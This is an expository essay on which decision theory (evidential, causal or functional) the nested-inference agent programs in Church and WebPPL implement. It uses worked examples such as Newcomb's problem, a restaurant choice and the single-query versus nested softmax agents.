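# Which decision theory nested-inference agent programs implement by default

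## Agent programs and the decision theories they could implement

A probabilistic programming language has built-in random choices and a command that computes the probability of each result of a program. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence use these languages to model agents. The agent is usually a short program that draws a candidate action at random, simulates its consequences, scores the outcome, and assigns higher probability to actions that score higher. This pattern developed in two languages, Church (2008) and its successor WebPPL.

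Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what will happen. Its main schools agree on nearly all everyday choices. They disagree when an action is evidence of something it does not cause, for example when someone has predicted the action and already acted on that prediction. A programmer can write an agent in Church or WebPPL without knowing about this dispute. The program will still give an answer in such cases, because it has to compute some number for each action, and that answer will agree with some schools and not others.

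### Queries, explained with three coins

An online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2016), teaches agent modelling in WebPPL. Its chapter on agents as programs has a small example with three coins. With longer names for the coins than in the copy of the chapter's source text that StampyAI keeps in a dataset of writing on AI alignment, it looks like this:

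```
Infer(function() {
  var first = flip(0.5);
  var second = flip(0.5);
  var third = flip(0.5);
  condition(first + second + third === 2);
  return first;
});
```

The function in the brackets after `Infer` is an ordinary random program. Each run flips three fair coins (heads counts as 1, tails as 0) and returns the value of the first. `Infer` runs the program many times, or goes through every possible run, and returns the distribution of the result. Church calls the same construct `query`.

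Without the `condition` line, there are eight equally likely runs, and the first coin is heads in four of them. The `condition` line discards every run that fails its test, leaving the three with exactly two heads. The first coin is heads in two of those three, so the query returns heads with probability 2/3.

A softer command is `factor(x)`, which keeps every run and multiplies its weight by e to the power x. Put `factor(first + second + third)` in place of the `condition` line and a run with three heads gets weight e³, about 20, while a run with no heads gets weight 1. The first coin now comes up heads with probability e/(1+e), or 0.73. All tails is still possible, but its probability falls from 12.5 percent to about 2 percent. Only differences between factors matter here: add 100 to the factor of every run and the distribution stays the same, because the query rescales all the weights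 to sum to 1. (A failed `condition` is the limiting case, a factor of minus infinity.)

`Infer` is also an ordinary function, so a program can call it inside another query. This is called nesting, and it changes the arithmetic. Suppose an outer query draws a number n, either 2 or 3 with equal chance, and then calls an inner query that flips the three coins and conditions on exactly n heads. In the inner query, the probability that the first coin is heads is 2/3 if n = 2 and 1 if n = 3. The outer query averages these probabilities to get 5/6.

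Without the inner query, a single query contains the draw of n, the coins and the condition. Four runs survive, three with n = 2 and one with n = 3, and the first coin is heads in three of the four, so the probability of heads is 3/4. The two programs contain the same draws and the same test, but they give different results because an inner query rescales the probabilities of its surviving runs to sum to 1 before it passes anything outward. Its `condition` can rule out coin sequences but cannot make n = 2 more likely. In the single query, the same `condition` raises the probability of n = 2 from 1/2 to 3/4.

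### The standard nested program

An agent program of the usual kind puts a forecast in the inner query and a choice in the outer one. The chapter calls its version `softMaxAgent`. The program below does the same computation as the one in StampyAI's copy, with the forecast moved to the top:

```
var softMaxAgent = function(state) {
  var expectedUtility = function(option) {
    return expectation(Infer(function() {
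      return utility(transition(state, option));
    }));
  };
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions);
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(action));
    return action;
  });
};
```

The programmer supplies a list of `actions`, a function `transition` that takes a state and an action and returns the next state (usually at random), a function `utility` that turns a state into a number, and the constant `alpha`.

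The helper function at the top, `expectedUtility`, does the forecasting. It opens the inner query, which runs `transition` on the state and a candidate action (here called `option`) and hands the next state to `utility`. `expectation` averages the resulting numbers over all the inner runs. The second `Infer` opens the outer query, whose result will be a distribution over actions. Its first line draws a candidate action. The distribution it draws from is the action prior, and here every action has the same chance. The next line calls the helper on that action, and `factor` multiplies the weight of the run by e to the power of `alpha` times the average that comes back. Finally, `return action` makes the action the thing whose distribution the outer query reports. Written as a formula, with EU for expected utility:

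```
P(a)  is proportional to  prior(a) × e^(alpha × EU(a))
```

In the chapter's example, Tom chooses between two restaurants. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The inner query therefore returns 3.2 for Italian (−2 + 3.6 + 1.6) and 5.3 for French (−0.5 + 5.4 + 0.4). With `alpha` at 1, the gap of 2.1 makes the outer query return French with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.1), about 0.89. With `alpha` at 0, the utilities have no effect and Tom picks at random. With `alpha` at 5, he picks Italian only about three times in a hundred thousand.

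This kind of choice is called softmax. The same chapter also has a program called `maxEUAgent`, which uses the same inner query and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. So the outer query controls how sharply the agent prefers better-scoring actions. The scores come from the inner query and the programmer's code in `transition`.

### Where the pattern came from

Nesting and choice by inference both go back to *Church* (2008), the paper in which Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues introduced the Church language. They defined a query as sampling from a program subject to a condition, and made it an ordinary procedure that programs can nest. They also noted that a query inside a query can represent one agent reasoning about another.

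They also gave an example of planning as inference, which finds a good action by assuming that things turned out well and inferring what the agent must have done. Their method comes from Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006) and turns rewards into the probability of one final reward. The example is a "red-light" game. The light is red or green with equal chance, "go" moves the player one step forward, and going on red sends the player back to the start with some probability (0.7 in the run they report). The player wants to be past position 5 when the game ends. The query draws an action, simulates the rest of the game, and conditions on getting the reward. Near the start, the player often runs the red light because it has little to lose. The probability of doing so falls as the player approaches position 5 and drops sharply once the player is past it. They note that behaviour stays fairly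 random even at the extremes, and they attribute this to the softmax formulation.

That program draws the action and simulates the future in the same query, with no inner query to compute the average. It therefore belongs to the family of single-query programs, unlike `softMaxAgent`.

Cognitive scientists then used the simple form as a building block for modelling how people understand each other. *Inference about inference*, a chapter of the web textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, gives the example of Sally at a vending machine. A query called `choose-action` samples a button, conditions on Sally getting the food she wants, and returns the button. An observer who sees her press a button can infer what she wanted by wrapping a second query around the first.

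In one version, button a gives a bagel nine times in ten and otherwise a cookie, while button b gives either food half the time. Sally presses b. Intuitively she wanted the cookie, since someone after a bagel would have pressed a, and the nested program gives the same answer. In the inner query, a cookie-seeker presses b with probability 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and a bagel-seeker with probability 0.5/1.4, or 0.36. If the two goals start out equally likely, the outer query therefore puts about 70 percent on the cookie. Flattening the two queries into one removes the rescaling seen in the coin example and gives 50 percent, because button b by itself favours neither food.

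Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, made this the basis of a general way to model theory of mind, meaning one person's grasp of what another believes and wants. A later textbook chapter by Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, credits them with using an embedded query to model another agent's choices. The word "nested" can mislead because the layers represent different things in different programs. In the Sally program, the inner query is Sally's choice and the outer query is an observer's inference about her. In `softMaxAgent`, which has no observer, the inner query is the forecast and the outer query is the choice, so adding an observer would require a third layer.

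The book by Evans and colleagues combined the pieces for WebPPL, which is based on JavaScript and runs in a browser. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford, announced the book as part of a project to build richer models of human planning, including biases and limits, and to predict behaviour from given preferences and beliefs. This purpose explains the softmax rule. People do not always take the best option, and a model that allows for mistakes can still be used to infer their preferences from what they do. The project's purpose probably also explains why the choice of decision theory got so little attention. Whether Tom gets a good meal depends on the restaurant and on luck, and nothing that pushes him towards French food also changes how well the French kitchen cooks.

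*Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, teaching material on data analysis, reuses the book's restaurant agent almost line for line, with `alpha` turned into an argument of the function. WebPPL is no longer under active development, but Evans and colleagues ship the book with a frozen build from 2019 so that the examples still run. Anyone can paste in the twelve lines above and change `transition`.

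Somebody working on the book noticed the question of decision theory. Before introducing `softMaxAgent`, the chapter shows a single-query program in which Tom wants pizza. The program draws a restaurant, conditions on pizza, and returns the restaurant. The text explains that one imagines observing the preferred consequence and infers the action that caused it. Directly after that explanation, StampyAI's copy of the source has a comment that a browser would not display, which reads "address evidential vs causal decision theory?" The rest of the chapter does not address the question.

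The six words show only that someone had this worry, and they appear beside the single-query program. The chapter does not address whether the nested program gives any cause for the same worry.

### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all score an action by its expected utility and pick the highest score. For each possible outcome o they multiply its utility U(o) by a probability, and then they add up the products. They differ in which probability they use:

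```
EDT:  V(a) = sum over o of  U(o) × P(o | a)
CDT:  V(a) = sum over o of  U(o) × P(o | do(a))
FDT:  V(a) = sum over o of  U(o) × P(o | do(decision function outputs a))
```

P(o | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, how likely o is among the cases in which the agent takes action a. The notation do(a) means intervening to set the action to a by overwriting the line that computes it, so that the action's usual causes no longer affect it.

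An example that Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues use for another purpose shows the difference between conditioning and intervening. In their program, it rains on a given day with probability 0.3, and either rain or a sprinkler can wet the grass. Conditioning on wet grass raises the probability of rain above 0.3, since rain is one of the possible causes. Overwriting the function that computes wet grass so that it always returns true leaves the probability of rain at 0.3, because the grass is then wet whether or not it rained, as if someone had hosed it.

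Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum describe an intervention on a program as setting the inputs of some functions by hand and recomputing everything downstream. In one example with two billiard balls, they find out whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not hit it. They set ball A's velocity to zero shortly before the collision and run the rest of the simulation again.

EDT treats an agent's action as evidence about its causes, just as seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain. CDT treats the action as an intervention, like wetting the grass with a hose, which leaves the probability of rain unchanged. FDT also intervenes, but on the output of the function that produces the choice, so the output changes everywhere the function runs. If a second computer predicts the agent by running a copy of its code, FDT treats the copy's result as changing along with the agent's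 action, while CDT holds the copy's result fixed.

All three formulas give 3.2 and 5.3 for Tom's restaurants, because nothing that influences his choice affects the meal in any other way and nobody is running a copy of him.

### The two-box problem

A case that does separate them is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. With small payoffs, it goes like this. An agent faces two boxes. One is open and visibly contains 1. The other is opaque and contains either 10 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice. The predictor put 10 in the opaque box on a forecast of one-boxing and left it empty on a forecast of two-boxing. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The payoffs are:

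| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

EDT treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. Among agents who one-box, 90 percent find the box full, so one-boxing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Among those who two-box, 10 percent find it full, so two-boxing is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 55 percent.

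Under CDT, the contents of the box are already settled, so intervening on the choice cannot change them. If the agent assigns probability q to the box being full, one-boxing is worth 10q and two-boxing is worth 10q + 1. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly 1 more, whatever the value of q.

FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor makes its forecast. If the predictor runs the agent's decision function, with an error one time in ten, then setting the function's output also sets the forecast, and FDT assigns 9 to one-boxing and 2 to two-boxing, as EDT does. If the predictor relies on an outward trait that only correlates with one-boxing, the function's output doesn't affect the forecast, and FDT favors two-boxing by 1, as CDT does.

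A program has to specify that mechanism, even though the statement of the puzzle can leave it open. Anyone who codes the two-box problem into `softMaxAgent` has to write a line that fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and has to choose where to put that line relative to the one that draws the action.

The terms used to describe the pattern don't settle which decision theory these agents implement, because some suggest EDT and others CDT. A query computes conditional probabilities, and EDT's formula contains a conditional probability, which suggests the agents are evidential. But Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum describe the `transition` function as a causal model that takes an action and produces the next state, which sounds like CDT.

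With `alpha` at 1 and a uniform action prior, the outer query returns one-boxing with probability 0.999 if one-boxing scores 9 and two-boxing scores 2. If two-boxing scores 1 higher than one-boxing, the query returns one-boxing with probability 0.27, for any value of q. These results are easy to tell apart. It is still an open question which one a programmer would get by copying the twelve lines and filling in `transition` in whatever way seems natural, without considering decision theory.

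## What the standard nested program computes

The twelve lines of `softMaxAgent` take a known state as input. In the two-box problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so the program needs one more line that draws the state at random. The textbook chapter has such a line in its exercise on the Monty Hall puzzle. Alice, on a game show, picks one of three doors. The host, Monty, opens another door and reveals a goat, and Alice then decides whether to switch to the third door. In StampyAI's copy of the exercise, the inner query calls a function named `sampleState`, which places the car, Alice's first pick and Monty's door at random. It then works out what switching or staying would bring. With the same line added, the helper function in `softMaxAgent` becomes the following, and the outer query stays as it was:

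```
var expectedUtility = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var state = sampleState();
    return utility(transition(state, option));
  }));
};
```

With a car worth 10, the inner query returns 3.33 for staying and 6.67 for switching, the textbook answer to the puzzle.

### The choice rule, line by line

An outer run that draws the candidate action a at the line `var action = uniformDraw(actions)` gets the weight prior(a), which is 1/2 if there are two actions.

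The next line calls `expectedUtility(action)` and so starts the inner query with `option` equal to a. The inner query draws a state s with probability b(s), where b stands for the agent's belief about the hidden state. Then `transition` returns a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The inner query has no `condition` or `factor`, so the probabilities of its runs already sum to 1 and rescaling changes nothing. The average utility over all these runs is:

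```
EU(a) = sum over s of  b(s) × [ sum over s′ of  T(s′ | s, a) × U(s′) ]
```

The part in brackets is the average utility of taking action a in state s, or U(T(s,a)) for short. The `factor` line brings the weight of the outer run to prior(a) × e^(alpha × EU(a)), and dividing by the total over all actions gives the choice rule in full:

```
P(a) = prior(a) × e^(alpha × EU(a))  /  sum over all actions c of  prior(c) × e^(alpha × EU(c))
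```

If actions a and b have equal priors, then P(a)/P(b) = exp(α(EU(a) − EU(b))), where EU is expected utility.

The derivation assumes that `Infer` enumerates every possible run. The code for the restaurant agent in *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* explicitly sets this method for both queries. If the inner query takes random samples instead, EU(a) has some sampling error.

The belief b can contain anything the agent observed before choosing. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used the same choice rule to infer what people want when they hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. One of their examples is someone who might be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it's closed. Their agent starts with a belief p(s), makes an observation o, and updates:

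```
p(s | o)  is proportional to  p(s) × p(o | s)
```

The program then averages utility over states drawn from p(s | o), which is conditioned on the observation but not on the candidate action.

### How the action reaches the inner query

The outer query draws an action, such as "both boxes", and passes it to the inner query by calling `expectedUtility(action)`. This is the step that matters for decision theory, because inside the inner query the action is a constant, `option`. The inner query never draws `option`, so it can't make "both boxes" more likely in one hidden state than in another. `sampleState()` takes no arguments, so it draws the hidden state from the same distribution for every action.

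This is what an intervention does. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a single decision with a hidden state s, an action a and an outcome o. They write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes (its "parents"):

```
P(s, a, o) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(o | s, a)
```

The middle factor contains whatever influences the agent's choice. To intervene, they delete it and set the action to a wherever else it occurs:

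```
P(s, o | do(a)) = P(s) × P(o | s, a)
```

In the inner query, `sampleState` supplies the first of these two factors and `transition` supplies the second, but no code corresponds to P(a | s).

Passing the action as an argument isn't enough to make the program compute CDT. Leonard Savage's older decision theory relies on a function that, like the inner query, takes an action and returns a distribution over outcomes. Everitt and colleagues point out that Savage's formula gives CDT if the function returns P(o | do(a)) and EDT if it returns P(o | a). A programmer could write `sampleState(option)` and have it return the states that usually accompany that action. The outer query would look the same, but the scores would be EDT's. Anyone auditing such a program therefore has to check that the line that draws the hidden state doesn't read the action.

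Agents that plan several steps ahead also pass the action as an argument. In the program that Evans and colleagues published in 2015, the expected-utility function takes the current action, draws the next state, and calls the agent again to draw the next action. The current action can affect the forecast of later actions only through the next state. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent gets the same forecast of its next observation whether it intervenes on its next action alone or on its whole plan. This does not hold for evidential agents, because a plan can be evidence about the hidden state before the agent carries out any of it.

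### The match with causal decision theory

CDT has several versions, and the inner query fits one of them term by term. In the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Brian Skyrms separates the factors that an agent's act may influence from those it may not. He writes K for a full specification of everything outside the agent's influence, and C for something the agent may influence. The expected utility of an act A is then:

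```
EU(A) = sum over K of  P(K) × [ sum over C of  P(C | K and A) × U(C and K and A) ]
```

With s for K and s′ for C, this is the formula for EU(a) above, except that Skyrms's utility can depend on the whole situation, while `utility` depends only on the next state. If the agent cares about the act itself, for example because it takes effort, the programmer has to record that in the next state.

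The weight on K is its unconditional probability, P(K), not its probability given the act. David Lewis's 1981 version also uses unconditional probabilities, averaging over what he calls dependency hypotheses, which are complete statements of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The two-box problem has two such hypotheses. In one, taking only the opaque box yields 10 and taking both yields 11. In the other, the amounts are 0 and 1.

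Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start by asking what would happen if the agent performed each act. They weight outcomes by the probability of statements of the form "if I were to do A, S would happen". The inner query answers their question by simulation. If the random draws of one inner run are held fixed and `option` changes from one box to both, the contents of the opaque box stay the same. Every state that comes from `sampleState()` passes Gibbard and Harper's test for causal independence, which Dorst quotes in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. Under that test, a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold under one act exactly when it would hold under the other.

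Skyrms's formula is still the closest description of the code because `transition` can contain coin flips. If nobody flipped a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads. Gibbard and Harper's statements then lack the probabilities their formula requires, while Skyrms's formula uses only the chance of heads.

All this assumes that the programmer has put the right things into `sampleState`. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. A programmer makes the same mistake by having `sampleState` return "pass" or "fail". The inner query would then give each result the same probability whether or not the student studies, so studying would always score lower by the disutility of the effort. CDT does not endorse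 the student's reasoning, since studying affects the result. In the two-box problem, "the forecast is right" is also a bad choice of hidden state, because the forecast has already been made and the agent's choice settles whether it is right.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to rewrite a model so that it has only one hidden state, with all the uncertainty moved into what happens after the action. This doesn't change the probability of each outcome after each action, or EDT's recommendations. CDT's recommendations can change, because the two theories agree whenever there is only one hidden state. A nested program whose `transition` reproduces only how often each outcome follows each action will therefore return EDT's numbers. The modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues describe a general principle for this as an open question.

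### When evidential decision theory gives the same scores

So the inner query computes CDT's formula. It doesn't follow that the program disagrees with EDT. To apply EDT, one needs a joint distribution that includes the action, and the program's own model supplies one:

```
P(s, a, o) = prior(a) × b(s) × P(o | s, a)
```

The factor for the action is just prior(a), because `uniformDraw(actions)` doesn't depend on any other random variable in the program. In the language of causal graphs, the action has no parents. Now condition on the action:

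```
P(o | a) = P(a, o) / P(a)
         = [ sum over s of  prior(a) × b(s) × P(o | s, a) ] / prior(a)
         = sum over s of  b(s) × P(o | s, a)
         = P(o | do(a))
```

The prior cancels as long as prior(a) is above 0. The last step uses the definition of intervention from Everitt and colleagues, with b(s) as P(s). The proof also works with more variables, because conditioning on a parentless action divides the joint probability by prior(a), and intervening deletes the factor prior(a), so the results are equal.

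Everitt and colleagues describe the general difference between EDT and CDT in terms of the belief about a hidden state s. EDT gives it the probability P(s | a), and CDT gives it P(s). These are equal when nothing connects the action a to the hidden state.

The proof also requires that the program not condition on anything downstream of the action. Two fair coin flips are independent, but among runs with exactly one head, heads on the first coin means tails on the second. Similarly, a `condition` that depends on both the action and the hidden state can make them dependent, even though neither affects the other. The prior would still cancel, but P(s | a) would no longer equal b(s).

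The outer query's `factor` is downstream of the action, but it doesn't change P(o | a) because it depends on the action alone. It multiplies P(a, o) and P(a) by the same amount, so it cancels just as the prior did. The softmax weighting therefore changes only how often the program picks each action. A factor that also depended on the hidden state would not cancel.

EDT and CDT therefore rank the actions identically in the program's own model. FDT does too, if no other line runs the agent's decision function. The nested program is causal in form because it computes the formula with do(a). But its choices are evidence for CDT over EDT only if the world model contains a correlation between the action and the hidden state and the program ignores that correlation.

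The twelve lines have no obvious place for such a correlation. Everitt and colleagues formalise Newcomb's problem by making a full and an empty box equally likely, one-boxing very likely if the box is full, and two-boxing very likely if it's empty. P(a | s) thus represents the predictor's accuracy, as if the contents of the box were a hidden influence on the choice. A programmer who translates their model into the nested program would carry over P(s) and P(o | s, a) but lose P(a | s), and the predictor's accuracy with it, because the program draws its actions from a prior that doesn't depend on the state.

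Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, made much the same point about agents in general. She models what an agent imagines "would" happen if it took an action as an intervention on a causal graph of the kind Judea Pearl developed. The simplest agent she describes intervenes on the node for its own action, trying each setting while leaving the probabilities of everything else unchanged, and compares the results. In the nested program, the outer query supplies the settings and the function argument puts them in place.

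Salamon also points out that this design assumes the action is uncorrelated with the other nodes. To describe Newcomb's problem to such an agent, a programmer has to give the forecast a probability that doesn't depend on the agent's choice, and the agent then takes both boxes. She calls this agent a causal decision theorist, as she understands the term. Her two other designs, which search over settings of the agent's physical make-up and of its algorithm's output respectively, both one-box.

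In the comments, a reader asked why the agents only ever set nodes that have no parents. The reply was that the parents could be drawn, but the decision procedure would ignore them, so the agent has to treat its action as unrelated to everything except its effects. Her graphs and the program differ slightly here. CDT and EDT can recommend different actions when a graph gives the action parents that the agent ignores, but the program as written gives the action no parents. Whether that makes the random draw itself an intervention is a separate question.

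### The two-box problem with an independent box

The most direct way to code the two-box problem is to fill the opaque box at random in `sampleState`:

```
var actions = ['opaque only', 'both'];
var alpha = 1;

var sampleState = function() {
  return flip(0.5) ? 'full' : 'empty';
};

var transition = function(state, option) {
  var opaque = (state === 'full') ? 10 : 0;
  var visible = (option === 'both') ? 1 : 0;
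  return opaque + visible;
};

var utility = function(amount) { return amount; };
```

The inner query returns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for taking only the opaque box and 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 for taking both. The outer query gives these actions weights proportional to e⁵, about 148.4, and e⁶, about 403.4, so it returns two-boxing with probability 403.4/551.8, or 0.731. With `alpha` at 5, the probability rises to 0.993.

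EDT gives the same scores in this model. The model draws the action uniformly and sets the box's contents with a fair coin, so the four combinations are equally likely. One-boxing yields 10 or 0, an average of 5, and two-boxing yields 11 or 1, an average of 6. An evidential agent with these beliefs would also take both boxes, so the program's two-boxing is not evidence that it implements CDT rather than EDT.

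Changing the probability of a full box doesn't help, because two-boxing still scores exactly 1 more and the choice depends only on that difference. With `alpha` at 1:

| Probability that the box is full | Score for opaque box only | Score for both boxes | Probability of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 0.731 |

The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to write `flip(0.9)` because the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. One-boxing then scores 9, as it does under EDT when the predictor is taken into account, but two-boxing scores 10 when it should score 2. In this code, 0.9 is the probability that the box is full whatever the agent does, and the predictor's accuracy is still not represented.

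Learning from experience doesn't fix this either. Suppose the original agent, with `flip(0.5)`, plays many times against a real predictor who is right 90 percent of the time after either choice. The agent one-boxes in 26.9 percent of games, so the box is full in 0.269 × 0.9 + 0.731 × 0.1, or 31.5 percent of them. It wins 0.269 × 9 + 0.731 × 2 = 3.88 on average, well below the 5.73 that its scores imply. The programmer notices the gap and replaces 0.5 with the observed 0.315. The scores become 3.15 and 4.15, so the agent two-boxes exactly as often as before, and the average forecast is now 3.88, which matches the winnings. But the agent still wins 9 on average when it one-boxes and 2 when it two-boxes. The programmer would have to compare forecast and winnings separately for each action to find the fault.

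## Whether utility is averaged before or after the action is weighted

The standard nested program averages utility in its inner query and only then weights the action. A shorter program leaves out the inner query and weights each run by the utility of the one outcome that the run happened to draw:

```
var singleQueryAgent = function(state) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions);
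    var outcome = transition(state, action);
    factor(alpha * utility(outcome));
    return action;
  });
};
```

This version makes different choices from the other, even in problems where EDT, CDT and FDT all agree, although it uses the same `transition`, `utility` and `alpha` and looks like a tidier way to write the same agent. Anyone auditing an agent program should therefore check which version it uses before asking about decision theory.

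A run that draws action a and outcome o has probability prior(a) × P(o | a), and the `factor` line multiplies this by e to the power of alpha × U(o). The query reports only the action, so it adds up the weights of all the runs that share an action:

```
Nested:        P(a) is proportional to  prior(a) × e^(alpha × [ sum over o of  P(o | a) × U(o) ])
Single query:  P(a) is proportional to  prior(a) × [ sum over o of  P(o | a) × e^(alpha × U(o)) ]
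```

The nested program averages utility over an action's possible outcomes and then takes the exponential, while the single-query program takes the exponential of each outcome's utility before averaging. If every action has one certain outcome, there is nothing to average and the programs agree. When an action's possible outcomes differ in utility, the single-query program gives it a larger weight because the exponential curve bends upwards, and a wide spread of utilities can make that weight much larger.

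It's easy to write the second program by accident. In StampyAI's copy of the textbook chapter, when Evans and colleagues move from Tom's pizza to his restaurants, they explain that he now wants the action with better outcomes on average, rather than the one most likely to bring the best outcome. They represent this by switching from `condition` to `factor`. Their code also wraps the forecast in `expectation`, which is what produces the average. A reader who only replaces `condition` with `factor` gets the single-query program.

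### The restaurants with a single query

With `alpha` at 1, a bad meal (−10) has weight e^−10, or 0.00005. A good meal (6) has weight 403.4 and a spectacular one (8) has weight 2,981. Multiplying by the probabilities gives:

| | Bad | Good | Spectacular | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.2 × 0.00005 = 0.00001 | 0.6 × 403.4 = 242.1 | 0.2 × 2,981 = 596.2 | 838.3 |
| French | 0.05 × 0.00005 = 0.000002 | 0.9 × 403.4 = 363.1 | 0.05 × 2,981 = 149.0 | 512.1 |

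The single-query program returns Italian with probability 838.3/1,350.4, or 0.62. The nested program computes values of 3.2 for Italian and 5.3 for French, and returns French with probability 0.89.

If a bad meal means serious food poisoning and is worth −1,000, the nested program's scores drop to −194.8 for Italian and −44.2 for French, so it almost never picks Italian. The single-query program still picks Italian with probability 0.62, because it already gave bad meals almost no weight.

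Raising `alpha` doesn't help. With the original utilities:

| Alpha | Nested program: probability of French | Single-query program: probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.99997 | 0.20 |

At a low `alpha`, the single-query agent prefers French, by at most about 52 to 48. It prefers Italian once `alpha` passes about 0.35. As `alpha` rises further, spectacular meals increasingly dominate the sum, and the probability of Italian approaches 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8.

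The query also changes its estimate of how well the kitchens cook. If the last line returns the outcome along with the action, the Italian meal is spectacular in 596.2/838.3 of the weighted runs, which is 71 percent. The kitchen manages this only 20 percent of the time. The same happens to a hidden state s that the program draws with probability b(s) and that, together with the action, fixes the outcome. The weight of each pair of action and state is:

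```
weight(a, s) = prior(a) × b(s) × e^(alpha × U(T(s,a)))
```

If a program weights an action by its utility in each state before averaging, states in which the agent does well gain probability and the others lose it. The nested program doesn't shift probability this way, because its `factor` uses only the action's average utility and so, for a given action, multiplies every state's weight by the same number.

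In the two-box problem with an independent box, the single query shifts the belief about the box without changing the choice. When a fair coin determines whether the box is full, the single-query weights for one-boxing are e^10 if it's full and 1 if it's empty. For two-boxing they are e^11 and e. Taking both boxes multiplies the weight by e in either state, so the program two-boxes with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731, just as the nested program does. But the same query raises the probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.99995. When the action and the box share a hidden cause, this shift in belief also affects the choice.

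### A taste for risk

The single-query agent does not follow EDT, although both formulas contain the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a) and the agent behaves as if choosing the Italian restaurant made a spectacular meal likely. EDT multiplies P(o | a) by the utility itself, which gives 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so it recommends that Tom choose the French restaurant. CDT and FDT recommend the same choice, since no correlation is involved.

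The agent's attitude to risk has changed. The logarithm of each total in the first table, divided by `alpha`, is the certain utility that the single-query program treats as equal to a visit. This is 6.73 for Italian and 6.24 for French, both well above the averages. Valuing a gamble at more than its average makes the agent risk-seeking.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) connects this to the entropic risk measure from control theory, which is the logarithm of the average exponential of total cost. Engineers use it when they want a controller to be sensitive to unusually high costs. With rewards in place of costs, the same expression is the objective of a popular form of planning as inference, which adds an "optimality variable", a made-up observation that the agent acted optimally. The probability of this observation grows exponentially with the reward.

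Tolpin shows the difference between the two orders of averaging with a one-step problem in which each action yields a utility of 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. Averaging first gives an action a weight of e^r, and exponentiating first gives it r × e + (1 − r). If r is 0.9 for one action and 0.1 for the other, the probability of choosing the better action is 0.690 when averaging first and 0.685 when exponentiating first. Both orders rank the actions the same way, and always will when there are only two possible utilities, because both weights rise with r. The ranking of Tom's restaurants reverses because they have three kinds of meal. Testing an agent only on games it can win or lose therefore won't reveal this problem.

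A program with an inner query can still exponentiate utility before averaging it. Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, model a chaser who hunts a runner through a map of Bremen. The chaser draws a possible route and calls a nested query that simulates the runner's routes. For each simulated route, the program counts the time steps during which the runner would be visible and raises e to the power of `alpha` times that count. Then it averages these exponentials. Seaman and colleagues note that averaging the reward over the simulated routes first, then exponentiating the result, would be a different estimation problem.

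The order of averaging and exponentiating also changes the chaser's choices. Suppose one route gives a certain 5 steps of visibility and another gives 10 steps or none with equal chance. If `alpha` is 1 and we ignore the weights from the runner's own planning, a chaser who averages utility first is indifferent between the routes. A chaser who exponentiates first gives the certain route a weight of e^5, about 148, and the gamble a weight of (e^10 + 1)/2, about 11,014, and so takes the gamble 98.7 percent of the time.

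### Goals that are either met or missed

Many agent programs have no utilities at all. They draw an action, simulate the result and `condition` on success, as in the pizza example and in Sally's vending machine. The weight of an action is then the weight of its surviving runs:

```
P(a) is proportional to  prior(a) × P(success | a)
```

With a uniform prior, conditioning on success ranks actions by their probability of success. This is also their expected utility if success is worth 1 and failure 0, so risk preference doesn't affect the ranking. But if one action succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the program picks the better one only two times in three, and it has no `alpha` parameter to raise that share. An uneven prior can outweigh the success rates. If the prior draws one action nine times in ten and that action succeeds 20 percent of the time, while the other succeeds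 90 percent of the time, their weights are 0.18 and 0.09, so the program picks the worse action twice as often as the better one.

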